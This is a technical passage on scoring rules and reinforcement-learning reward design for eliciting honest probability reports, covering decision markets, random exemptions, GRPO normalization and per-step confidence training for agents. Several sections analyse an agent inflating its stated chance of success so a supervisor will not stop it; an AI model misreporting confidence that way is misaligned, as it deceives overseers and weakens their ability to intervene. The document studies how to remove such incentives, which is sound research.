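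In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The trader then earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment.

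A trader can also profit by overstating an action's chance of success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives two actions an 80% and a 30% chance of success, while a trader believes the chances are 80% and 75%. The trader earns nothing by raising the second number to 75%, because the decision maker still chooses the first action. Raising it to 81% gets the second action chosen and earns the trader about 0.20. (Chen and Kash print 0.15, but their formula gives 0.20.) A later trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting the 81%, so the market can stay there.

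No scoring rule can make honesty strictly optimal for every forecast if the reports fully determine the action. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker won't choose, any report that leads to a different action has the same expected score for both of them. Honesty therefore can't be strictly best for both. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several solutions, including random choice, compensation and substitute outcomes, and treats them as interchangeable ways to get an outcome that the advice can't influence.

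### Letting some doubtful tasks continue

Chen and colleagues solve the problem with random choice. Every action keeps some chance of being chosen, and the decision maker divides the score by that chance. If φ is the chance of an action and S is the score of its forecast, the forecast adds

φ · (1/φ) · E[S] = E[S]

to the expected total. The chance cancels out, so an expert can't gain by changing which action is likely. Chen and colleagues prove that this works with any strictly proper score, and that in a market honesty is strictly optimal only if every action keeps some chance. For a single expert there are exceptions, but only for isolated reports.

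Choosing actions at random isn't enough on its own to make honest reports optimal. Chen and Kash describe a rule that chooses each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, and they pair it with a score that makes honesty strictly optimal for a single expert. But in a market that already shows the correct values of 80% and 70%, the next trader does best by changing both to 75%.

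Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the chances in the random draw, as long as they trust that none is zero. Sometimes uncertainty about other people's reports can replace the draw. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously, so none of them knows what decision the combined reports will lead to. Honesty can then be strictly optimal even though the decision rule is deterministic.

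The supervisor can use the same method by letting 5% of the tasks with reports below 70% continue and multiplying their scores by 20. The honest report of 60% is then worth 0.05 × 20 × 0.76 = 0.76, compared with 0.75 for a report of 70%.

If the agent reports at every step, a new draw at each step would soon require very large weights. A task with two reports below 70% would have a 0.25% chance of being allowed to continue after both draws, and would need a weight of 400. The supervisor can avoid this by drawing once, before the task starts, and secretly exempting 5% of tasks from being stopped. A task whose reports all stay at 70% or above gets a weight of 1. An exempt task with any report below 70% gets a weight of 20 on all its reports, including the earlier ones, because stopping would have hidden the outcome for those too. The expected total then equals the unweighted sum the agent would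 have received if nobody ever stopped it. Any reward for success needs the same weight, or the agent will still exaggerate to keep its chance of earning it.

The rewards become very noisy, though. With a 5% chance of continuing, an honest report of 60% earns nothing 95% of the time. Otherwise, it earns 16.8 points after a success or 12.8 after a failure. The table shows the standard deviation for different chances of continuing.

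| Chance of continuing | Weight | Standard deviation of the reward | After subtracting 0.76 from every score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.3 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 100 | 7.6 | 0.98 |

The last column shows a simple improvement, which is to subtract the same constant from each score before weighting it. This doesn't change the best report, because every report now has an expected weight of 1. With a 5% chance of continuing, it takes about 112,000 tasks to measure the average reward with a standard error of 0.01, which is the difference in average reward between reporting 60% and 70%. After subtracting 0.76 from each score, it takes about 1,900.

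The supervisor must also let some tasks run that the agent has flagged as doubtful. Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to do this may not be credible. A supervisor who sees a low report will be tempted to stop an exempt task anyway, and an agent that has learned to expect this will exaggerate again.

During training, a developer can often avoid the problem by letting every attempt run to the end while the code records where the supervisor would have stepped in. This works if the tasks run in a simulator where failure does no harm. All the weights are then 1, and the only drawback is the extra computation. Random exemptions are useful when attempts are too expensive or dangerous to always run to the end, or when the agent keeps learning after deployment. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses scores of this kind to train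 simulated agents that pool their information to choose an action.

### When the decision maker always takes the best action

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a decision maker who refuses to randomize and always follows an expert's recommendation. The expert recommends an action and forecasts its result. An ordinary Brier score gives the expert a reason to recommend an action that is certain to fail, because its result is the easiest to forecast. The score encourages deliberate wrong answers for the same reason.

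They prove that a score that rewards honest recommendations can also strictly reward honesty about the *expected value* of the recommended action, but not about anything else, such as the spread of possible results. Suppose two actions have the same expected value, but the score rewards the expert more for forecasting the first. If the first action became very slightly worse, the expert would still get a larger reward by recommending it, and the decision maker would get the wrong advice.

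The scores that do work amount to giving or selling shares in the project to the expert. The price rises with each share, so the expert keeps buying until the price reaches what a share is worth, and the number bought reveals the project's expected value. Owning shares also makes the expert want the project to succeed. With several experts, the scores must not let any of them profit if the project fails.

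For a task that either succeeds or fails, the expected value is the probability of success. Suppose a share pays 1 after a success, and the price rises steadily from 0 to q as the expert buys q shares. The shares cost q²/2 in total, so the expert's profit is qY − q²/2. Doubling this gives 2qY − q², which equals Y − (q − Y)², the RLCR reward from the previous section. Its expected value is p² for an honest expert.

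This suggests another way to reward an agent that the supervisor might stop. Suppose the agent makes only one report, and a human who takes over succeeds 70% of the time. The agent gets the RLCR reward if it continues and a fixed 0.49 if the supervisor stops it. An honest agent that believes its chance of success is exactly 70% would also expect 0.49 from continuing. An agent that believes its chance is 60% expects 0.35 from continuing if it claims 70%, so it prefers to be stopped. One that believes its chance is 80% expects 0.64 from continuing with an honest report, so it prefers to continue.

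No randomization is necessary, but the supervisor gets less information. All reports below 70% earn 0.49, so the agent has no reason to distinguish 60% from 10%. Chen and Kash call a rule *quasi-strictly proper* if, as here, it strictly rewards honesty only about actions that the decision maker might take. If more reports follow, the fixed payment must also match the total that an agent at the threshold would expect to earn by continuing, which depends on how much it expects to learn. Boutilier's *compensation rules*, which Chen and colleagues mention, address a related problem by paying an expert who has preferences about the decision just enough to make up for an unwelcome one.

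### When an answer selects the next question

A report can also determine what the forecaster has to predict next. In their 2017 course project, *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions*, Ling and Manek imagine asking whether NASDAQ will do better than the New York Stock Exchange. The respondent's reported probability determines the chance of each of two follow-up questions. If the respondent gives NASDAQ a 60% chance, the follow-up has a 60% chance of being about two NASDAQ companies.

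Suppose the respondent is certain about the NASDAQ follow-up (expected score 0) but has no idea about the other (expected score −0.5). If the questioner adds the scores, the respondent should exaggerate NASDAQ's chances to get the easier question. With a Brier penalty that adds the squared errors for both answers, the best report is 12.5 percentage points too high, so a belief of 60% becomes a report of 72.5%.

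One remedy is to give the first question more weight. If its score counts ten times as much, the distortion falls to 1.25 points, and by Ling and Manek's bound it never exceeds 5 points, even with more than two options. (They say that a 5-point bound requires a weight of about 100, but their formula gives 10.) Each extra level of follow-up questions requires another factor of ten, so the first of four questions would have to count roughly a thousand times as much as the last.

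Their exact solution *multiplies* the scores. Let qᵢ be the reported chance of option i, which is also the chance of asking follow-up i, and let mᵢ be 1 plus the score on that follow-up, using a score that is never negative. The respondent receives (2 − qᵢ)·mᵢ if option i happens and −qᵢ·mᵢ if it doesn't. If pᵢ is the believed chance, follow-up i adds

qᵢ·(2pᵢ − qᵢ)·mᵢ = mᵢ·(pᵢ² − (qᵢ − pᵢ)²)

to the expected total, where mᵢ now stands for its expected value. Since mᵢ is positive, the best report is qᵢ = pᵢ, however easy or hard the follow-ups are. The questioner doesn't need to know how well the respondent expects to do on either.

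If a respondent reports more than twice the chance they believe an option has, the factor 2pᵢ − qᵢ is negative, and they gain by answering that option's follow-up as badly as possible. But that term also makes the total lower than honest reporting would, so lying never helps overall. A more serious limitation is that the proof treats the answers to the two questions as independent. An agent's successive reports about the *same* task share an outcome, so the second score would weight the first by an amount that depends on that outcome.

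Here too, the questioner can divide each follow-up's score by the chance of asking it before adding the scores, so that the expected reward from the follow-ups no longer depends on the first answer. In the example, the weights would be 1.67 and 2.5. These weights become very large only if a follow-up is unlikely, and every follow-up must have a nonzero chance of being asked.

### Stopping a market at random

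An episode can end at random without distorting reports, as long as the reports don't affect the chance of ending. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use random stopping deliberately, to score forecasts on questions that may never have a known answer. Their market works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a probability once.
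2. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability α.
3. The last k traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is scored against the *final* trader's report, which stands in for the truth.

If the final report is r, a trader who moved the forecast from q′ to q receives

r·ln(q/q′) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

For example, a trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the final report is 80% and loses 0.06 if it is 40%.

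As with Witkowski and colleagues' proxy scores, a trader's best report is what they expect the final report to be, provided they can't influence it. The final trader will know everything the earlier reports revealed, plus more. If everyone is honest, a trader's best guess of the final report is therefore their own current belief.

But later traders do see the report, so a trader might gain by misleading them, for instance by making them overconfident. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the report's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of informed traders who come afterwards. By their formula, six later traders are enough to make honesty strictly optimal if each trader has one clue that is right 80% of the time. More are needed if some clues are hard to tell apart, because a trader then loses very little by claiming to have seen a slightly different clue.

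The last k traders get a flat fee because too few people come after them for their reports to be scored. If they knew they were last, they would have no reason to be careful, and the final report would be a poor substitute for the truth. Random stopping keeps them from knowing. To score about 20 traders on average with k = 6, the organizer can set α to 1/26. Each trader then has a 21% chance of receiving only the flat fee, whatever they report. An organizer with k trusted people could instead put them at the end.

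Honesty is guaranteed to be an *equilibrium*, meaning that it is each trader's best strategy if the others are honest too, provided that the traders start from the same prior beliefs and their clues are independent given the true answer. Copies of one language model would probably violate the independence condition, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Other equilibria exist. For example, everyone could repeat the same number, but this pays nothing because nobody improves on the previous report. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test the market on real people, and call such tests the most important next step.

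When a supervisor stops a task, later reviewers could take the role of the final trader by estimating whether the agent would have succeeded. Their estimate would provide a score for the agent's honest 60% report, but the agent would still lose the later rewards because it was stopped.

### Ignoring later rewards, or paying for one report

A developer can remove the effect of later rewards by crediting each report only with its own score. Chen and colleagues call an expert *myopic* if it considers only the score of its current forecast, and their guarantee for markets covers only myopic experts. A myopic agent with a belief of 60% would ignore the 7.5 points and report honestly, because it would expect a score of 0.76 for the honest report and 0.75 for the exaggerated one. It would still exaggerate if stopping the task left the honest report unscored, so the developer also needs exempt tasks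 or a substitute outcome. The reward for finishing the task must not count towards the reports either. Actions do need credit for later results, so the training code has to treat actions and reports differently.

Experimental economists often pay participants for one randomly drawn decision instead of all of them. This keeps participants from using one answer to offset the risk of another, and from becoming bolder after winning something. The method assumes that they treat each decision as if it were the one they will be paid for, and that their answers don't affect which decisions they face later.

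Chen and colleagues use a similar idea to explain their method. A teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam can pick it at random and divide the score by the chance of picking that question. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded everything, so the student has no reason to neglect any question.

A student who answers the first question honestly still faces the later ones, but the supervisor stops an agent that reports honestly at the first step. Suppose the developer draws one of the eleven steps at random and rewards only the report made there, giving nothing if the agent never reached that step. An agent that reports 70% throughout has an expected reward of 0.75. An honest agent makes only the first report, so its expected reward is at most 0.76/11, or about 0.07. The random draw divides both totals by eleven, so reporting 70%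 still has the higher expected reward. The draw makes honesty optimal only if the supervisor also exempts the task from being stopped, so that the agent reaches all eleven steps whatever it reports.

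## How the training algorithm can change the probability being rewarded

Training algorithms often rescale rewards before updating a model, and this can change the probability the model learns to report. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, divides rewards by their standard deviation. If all the attempts forecast the same event, this division can weight "yes" and "no" outcomes unequally. When it does, the model learns to report a probability that differs from its own estimate.

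### One round of GRPO

Suppose the available evidence justifies a 70% chance that an event will happen. One round of training works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the question, each with its own reasoning and report.
2. The code scores every report against the outcome.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the attempt's *advantage*.
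5. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

The table follows four attempts scored with −(q − Y)². The event happens either for all four or for none of them.

| Report | Reward minus average, if the event happens | Reward minus average, if it doesn't | Expected value at a 70% chance | Expected value after division |
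| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −0.064 | 0.136 | −0.004 | −0.57 |
| 65% | −0.026 | 0.074 | 0.004 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.034 | −0.066 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.056 | −0.144 | −0.004 | 0.44 |

Before the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the reports closest to 70% get the highest average reward, as they should. But the standard deviation is 0.048 if the event happens and 0.111 if it doesn't. Dividing by it gives the rewards 2.3 times as much weight when the event happens as when it doesn't, so a report of 80% gets the highest average reward instead.

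Subtracting the average reward doesn't change which report is best, because the other attempts' rewards don't depend on this attempt's report. Including the attempt's own reward in an average over G attempts only multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 1/G. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, prove this for yes-or-no events, and *AlphaBet* extends the proof to questions with more options.

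### Squaring the odds

The size of the distortion follows from the best-report formula. Suppose the reports in a large group cluster around an average m, with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, a report q earns −(1 − q)², which has a slope of 2(1 − m) at m. The standard deviation of the rewards is therefore about 2(1 − m)s. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −q² and the standard deviation is about 2ms. Dividing by these gives the weights

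w₁ = 1 / (2(1 − m)s) and w₀ = 1 / (2ms),

so w₁/w₀ = m/(1 − m). The odds of the best report are the honest odds multiplied by this ratio:

p/(1 − p) · m/(1 − m).

If the model has already learned to report the true probability, m equals p and the division squares the odds. For a 70% event, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so the best report is 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the best report rises to 93%, and so on. The table shows how the best report changes with the current average.

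| Average report now | Best report for a 70% event | Best report for a 55% event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 60% | 78% | 65% |
| 70% | 84% | 74% |
| 80% | 90% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% |

In both columns, the best report is always above the current average m, so the reports keep rising until they reach the highest value allowed. This happens because of the division. Without it, the expected advantage of a report q is proportional to (p − m)(q − m), so higher reports no longer have an advantage once m reaches p. With the division, the expected advantage is about (2p − 1)(q − m)/s, so higher reports have an advantage whenever p is above 50%, no matter how high the reports already are. When p is below 50%, the reports fall towards zero.

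The same argument applies to the whole family of proper rules with a weight function v(t), described earlier, because both slopes contain the same factor v(m), which cancels. This family includes the Brier and logarithmic scores.

The derivation assumes large groups and a narrow spread of reports. If a large group's reports are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the rewards vary equally under both outcomes and the division causes no distortion. An untrained model with widely scattered reports may therefore improve at first and become overconfident later.

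Small groups can make this worse. With two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes the size of the difference between them, so the better report gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1. The higher report scores better whenever the event happens, so for a 70% event it wins 70% of the time, even if both reports are already far too high. Giving a prize to the better of two forecasters has the same flaw.

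### Bereket and Leskovec's experiments

Bereket and Leskovec used the logarithmic score as the reward and compared GRPO with RLOO, PPO, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO also omits this division, and it compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction.

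Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". In place of a language model, they used a table that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. GRPO drove the reports to 1% for every category where the chance of a "yes" was below 50%, and to 99% for every category where it was above. With the other methods, the reports were close to the true probabilities.

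In the second experiment, a language model with four billion parameters predicted the results of real biology experiments. Each question asked whether suppressing a certain gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The model made four attempts at each question during training.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
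| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The extreme reports account for the first calibration error of 0.239, because the model effectively claimed 99% confidence but was right about 75.1% of the time.

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a report falls. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The model trained with GRPO was also worse at ranking the questions by probability, since it gave the same number for a 55% event and a 95% event.

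The gene experiment probably overstates the damage a careful developer would see. GRPO's reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late version of the model to see where the reports would end up. A developer who stopped training when the held-out reward was highest would have kept an earlier version.

### When each attempt has its own outcome

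When a model states its confidence in its own answer, some attempts in a group may be right and others wrong. In a large group, all the attempts share one standard deviation, which barely depends on whether any particular answer is right. Dividing by it therefore rescales the whole update and leaves the best report unchanged.

In a small group, all the answers may happen to be right. The rewards then differ only because the reports differ, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the update. With four attempts and a 70% chance of being right, all four answers are right in 24% of groups and all four are wrong in only 0.8%. The magnified updates therefore mostly push confidence up.

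*EmoCaliber* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in a model that identifies the emotions conveyed by images. Under standard GRPO, the model's stated confidence was mostly above 90%. Removing the normalization and switching to a logarithmic reward fixed this, but because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much the normalization contributed to the problem.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the division doesn't change which answer is best. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups then maximizes 2·arcsin(√c) instead of the success rate c. An improvement therefore counts five times as much at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%. But both objectives increase with c, so the model still does best by answering every question correctly. This may explain why the division seemed harmless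 when developers used GRPO mainly for mathematics.

### Training one model to search and forecast

*AlphaBet* tests the division on agents that gather their own evidence. A single model searches an archive of dated news, reads articles, runs calculations and then reports a probability for each possible answer. It forecasts the same event on several dates, each time with access only to articles published by that date.

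The training set contains 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each has three to ten forecast dates, for a total of 3,965 dated tasks. All the events had already resolved, so the code could score every forecast as soon as the model made it. The model was publicly released before the first forecast date, so it couldn't have memorized the answers in its original training.

For each event and date, the model makes 16 attempts, and the algorithm compares them only with one another. Each forecast receives only its own score. One version keeps notes from one date to the next, but the algorithm doesn't reward the model for writing notes that improve later forecasts. This version did slightly worse than the one without notes.

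Training lowered the Brier penalty from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on questions from another benchmark, *FutureX*. These penalties add the squared errors for all the options, so they can be as high as 2. On the 230 events, the share for which the model's top answer was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%.

Training on several dates per event helped: the model reached 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event with the same number of attempts per update. The advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

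To find the source of the improvement, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same collected articles. The trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. When they instead kept the forecaster the same and changed which model had collected the articles, the trained model's articles lowered the penalty by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, which is the part that a distorted reward would damage.

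### The shifted target with many options

*AlphaBet*'s main training runs subtract the group's average but don't divide by the standard deviation. The paper derives what the division would do when a question has any number of options. Let pₖ be the probability of option k given the evidence, and σₖ the standard deviation of the group's rewards if option k turns out to be correct. The best report for option k is then

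(pₖ / (σₖ + ε)) / (p₁ / (σ₁ + ε) + … + p_K / (σ_K + ε)),

where K is the number of options and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the best-report formula with a weight of 1/(σₖ + ε) for each option. The best report is honest only if all the standard deviations are equal.

With three or more options, the distortion need not be overconfidence. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the best report is 67%, 20% and 13%. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the best report is 33%, 40% and 27%, which wrongly ranks the second option first.

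The formula holds for large groups whose attempts all use the same evidence. In training, attempts run different searches and find different articles, so the formula is only an approximation. The researchers therefore tested the division directly, with one pair of runs under the Brier score and another under the logarithmic score. The table gives the Brier penalty on all forecasts.

| Training reward | With the division | Without it |
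| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model's penalty was 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made the forecasts worse. The share of correct top answers didn't differ significantly within either pair. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the reports were too extreme.

Unusable forecasts account for about half of the gap in the first row. The run with the division produced 121 of them out of 3,188 forecasts, compared with 3 for the run without it, and each received the maximum penalty of 2. Leaving these out gives penalties of roughly 0.71 and 0.67. In the second pair, both runs produced few unusable forecasts, so almost all of that gap comes from the probabilities. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs.

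Other forecasting projects also leave out the division. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model under five proper scores, subtracting only the group's average. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to between 0.043 and 0.095, depending on the score. Training can therefore work without the division under very different proper scores, although they did no comparison runs with it.

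Turtel and colleagues also dropped a common penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it pulls reports away from the honest probability and toward the starting model's reports. Suppose the starting model's reports are normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true probability is 70%. Under the Brier score, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 lowers the best average report only slightly, to 69%, while a coefficient of 0.01 lowers it to 63%.

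### Dividing by the length of the response

Standard GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution to the model update by the number of tokens in the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this strengthens the reward for short correct responses and weakens the penalty for long incorrect ones. Their alternative, *Dr. GRPO*, removes both this division and the one by the standard deviation. In their experiments on mathematics problems, it kept responses from growing without limit and made the incorrect ones much shorter.

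As with a discount based on length, this distorts a confidence report only if the model states it before reasoning. The weights are then

w₁ = the average of 1/length over correct responses,

w₀ = the average of 1/length over incorrect responses.

Suppose every incorrect response is twice as long as every correct one. The ratio w₁/w₀ is then 2, and a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by reporting 82%. If incorrect responses were shorter than correct ones, the best report would be below the true probability. For an agent whose whole episode counts as one response, dividing by response length acts like averaging over the steps taken.

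The distortion could grow during training. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO tends to lengthen incorrect responses, which would increase w₁/w₀ and raise early confidence reports further. They fix this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, just as a forecasting score can be divided by the planned horizon.

Switching to PPO may not avoid the problem. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026), a paper on calibrating models, still gives GRPO's formula with both divisions.

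No published experiment seems to have isolated how this division affects stated probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and length. Bereket and Leskovec trained all their language models without the division, so their comparison can't show its effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalizations one at a time in a small model and found little difference, but it measured accuracy on mathematics problems after only 80 training steps.

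### Rewards that depend on the other attempts

Subtracting the group's average is harmless only if an attempt's report doesn't affect the other attempts' rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that break this condition, such as bonuses for answers that differ from the rest of the group. An attempt that raises the others' rewards also raises the average that GRPO subtracts, so GRPO penalizes it for helping them.

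In one of their examples, a model expresses probabilities without stating a number. To represent a population in which 70% would answer "yes", it can answer "yes" in 70% of its attempts. The reward for an answer is twice its share in the population, minus the fraction of the other attempts that gave the same answer. A group of attempts earns the highest expected reward if the model's probability of giving each answer equals that answer's share in the population.

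GRPO doesn't reach that match, even without dividing by the standard deviation. According to the paper's formula, the model ends up answering "yes" 100% of the time with groups of two or four, and 97% with groups of eight. Larger groups lower this towards 90%, but not to 70%.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the pattern on international survey questions with a nine-billion-parameter model. With two attempts per question, GRPO raised the squared error between the model's answers and the survey results from 0.20 to 0.49. Their method, *Team-GRPO*, which credits each attempt with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

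Dividing by the standard deviation didn't reduce the error. With two attempts, the error was about the same with the division (0.51) as without it (0.49). With four attempts, the division raised it from 0.18 to 0.21.

In another test, the model chose among four answers of different quality and received a bonus for variety. The best policy for the group would choose the top answer 54% of the time. With groups of four, GRPO should choose it 88% of the time without the division and 69% with it, and the trained model came within one percentage point of 69%. The division brought the policy closer to the best one, but only by chance. With groups of six, the division made almost no difference.

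Adding a bonus for good calibration across all the attempts in a group would make the reward group-dependent. If every attempt received the same bonus, subtracting the group's average reward would cancel it, and the model would learn nothing from it.

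## Training agents to state their confidence at every step

Hathidara trains agents to report a chance of success at every step of a task and scores each report against the final outcome, as in the example of the 50-step agent. The live training runs subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so they avoid the distortion Bereket and Leskovec measured. But other parts of the reward change which report is best.

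### One outcome and up to thirty reports

The tasks come from ALFWorld, the household simulator with a 30-step limit described earlier, and two other text-based environments, TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). At each step, a language model with seven billion parameters chooses an action, then states its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the episode will succeed. In ALFWorld, an episode that reaches the limit counts as a failure.

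Some earlier methods instead score an agent's confidence that its current step is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such reports can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong chance of success for the whole task. For example, when each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, all ten are right 35% of the time if the errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together.

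For a report q, Hathidara's basic reward is

r = 1 − (q − Y)² + 0.1·4q(1 − q) + 0.2·e,

where e is 1 if the agent writes its confidence in the correct format and 0 otherwise. The middle part, the *spread term*, is largest at 50%. Its purpose is to keep reports from collapsing to 0% or 100%.

The agent makes six attempts at each task. Every step of an attempt then receives the advantage

(Y − the group's success rate) + (r − the group's average r).

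At each step, the same number updates both the action and the confidence report. Each step therefore gets credit for the final outcome and its own confidence score, but not for the scores of later reports.

Hathidara also tests two changes to this reward. *Balancing* gives successes and failures equal total weight within each group. The *dispersion term* replaces the spread term and rewards reports far from the group's average.

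### Results on the live agent

The table shows results on 128 new ALFWorld tasks after 120 rounds of training. AUROC is the chance that a random step from a successful attempt has a higher stated confidence than a random step from a failed one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward | Average report, all steps | Average report, first three steps | Calibration error, all steps | Calibration error, first three steps | AUROC, first three steps |
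| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 48% | 48% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Correct format only | 47% | 48% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Brier and spread | 16% | 19% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Balanced Brier and spread | 16% | 18% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Brier and dispersion | 9% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Balanced Brier and dispersion | 8% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

All four confidence rewards bring the calibration error over all steps below 0.12, while the share of tasks solved stays at 19% to 20%. Among the 10% most confident early reports, the success rate rises from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

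Much of the improvement in calibration comes from learning that success is rare. Only about 5% of steps belong to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 5% would have almost no calibration error. Training lowers the Brier penalty over all steps from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that always reported the overall success rate would score in the same range. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belong to successful attempts, the trained agents have penalties of 0.137 to 0.157. Always reporting 20% would give about 0.16, so the agents' early reports contain some useful information.

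### What the step number reveals

Hathidara also trained on recordings of the untrained model's attempts in all three environments. The table gives the AUROC over all steps and compares the reports with a simple statistical model that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
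| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The simple model is clearly better in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Successful attempts tend to end early, so a step late in an episode probably belongs to a failure. In the 50-step example, ranking steps by their number alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, the same as the honest agent's reports. Within the first ten steps, both get 0.5.

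An honest report should use the step number, so matching this simple model isn't a sign of dishonesty. But an operator can read the step number without asking the agent. The last row of the table shows what the reports add beyond the step number. Before training, these adjusted values were close to 0.5 in all three environments. The WebShop result is less certain because the test data contained only about 20 successful steps.

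Lin and colleagues found something similar in existing agents with budgets of up to 50 steps. Across four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a predictor based on the step number.

### Depth, difficulty and foresight

A step from a successful attempt may have a higher report because the task is easy, because the episode is at an early stage, or because the agent can tell that this attempt is going well. Hathidara separates these explanations by restricting which reports are compared:

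- Averaging the reports for each task and comparing different tasks measures how well the agent judges difficulty.
- Comparing successful and failed attempts at the *same* task removes difficulty.
- Comparing those attempts at the same step number also removes depth, leaving only foresight about the attempt.

In ALFWorld, training mostly improves how well the agent's confidence distinguishes easier tasks from harder ones. In the first three steps, the AUROC between tasks rises from 0.83 to 0.85–0.90, although the gain is statistically clear for only one of the four rewards. Within tasks, the AUROC is 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 afterwards, with no clear improvement under any reward. The within-task evidence is weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

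Training also lets the agent judge difficulty sooner. In a separate check where the untrained agent always chose its most likely response, it reported exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, the AUROC at the first step is 0.64 to 0.70, even though the agent hasn't yet seen the result of any action.

Foresight within tasks improved during the first three steps of a live run in TextWorld, but comparison with an agent rewarded only for correct formatting did not establish that the confidence reward caused the improvement.

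### Which reports the rewards favour

The spread term makes the reward improper. Leaving out parts that don't depend on the report, the expected reward is

−(q − p)² + 0.4q(1 − q),

which is highest at

q = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

A belief of 90% becomes a report of 79%, and a belief of 0% becomes 14%. Only a belief of 50% stays the same.

Because this formula is linear, it also predicts the average report. About 5% of steps belong to successes, so the average over all steps should be about 18%. The measured average was 16%. If every belief is below 50%, the formula predicts a calibration error of about 0.13, compared with a measured 0.115.

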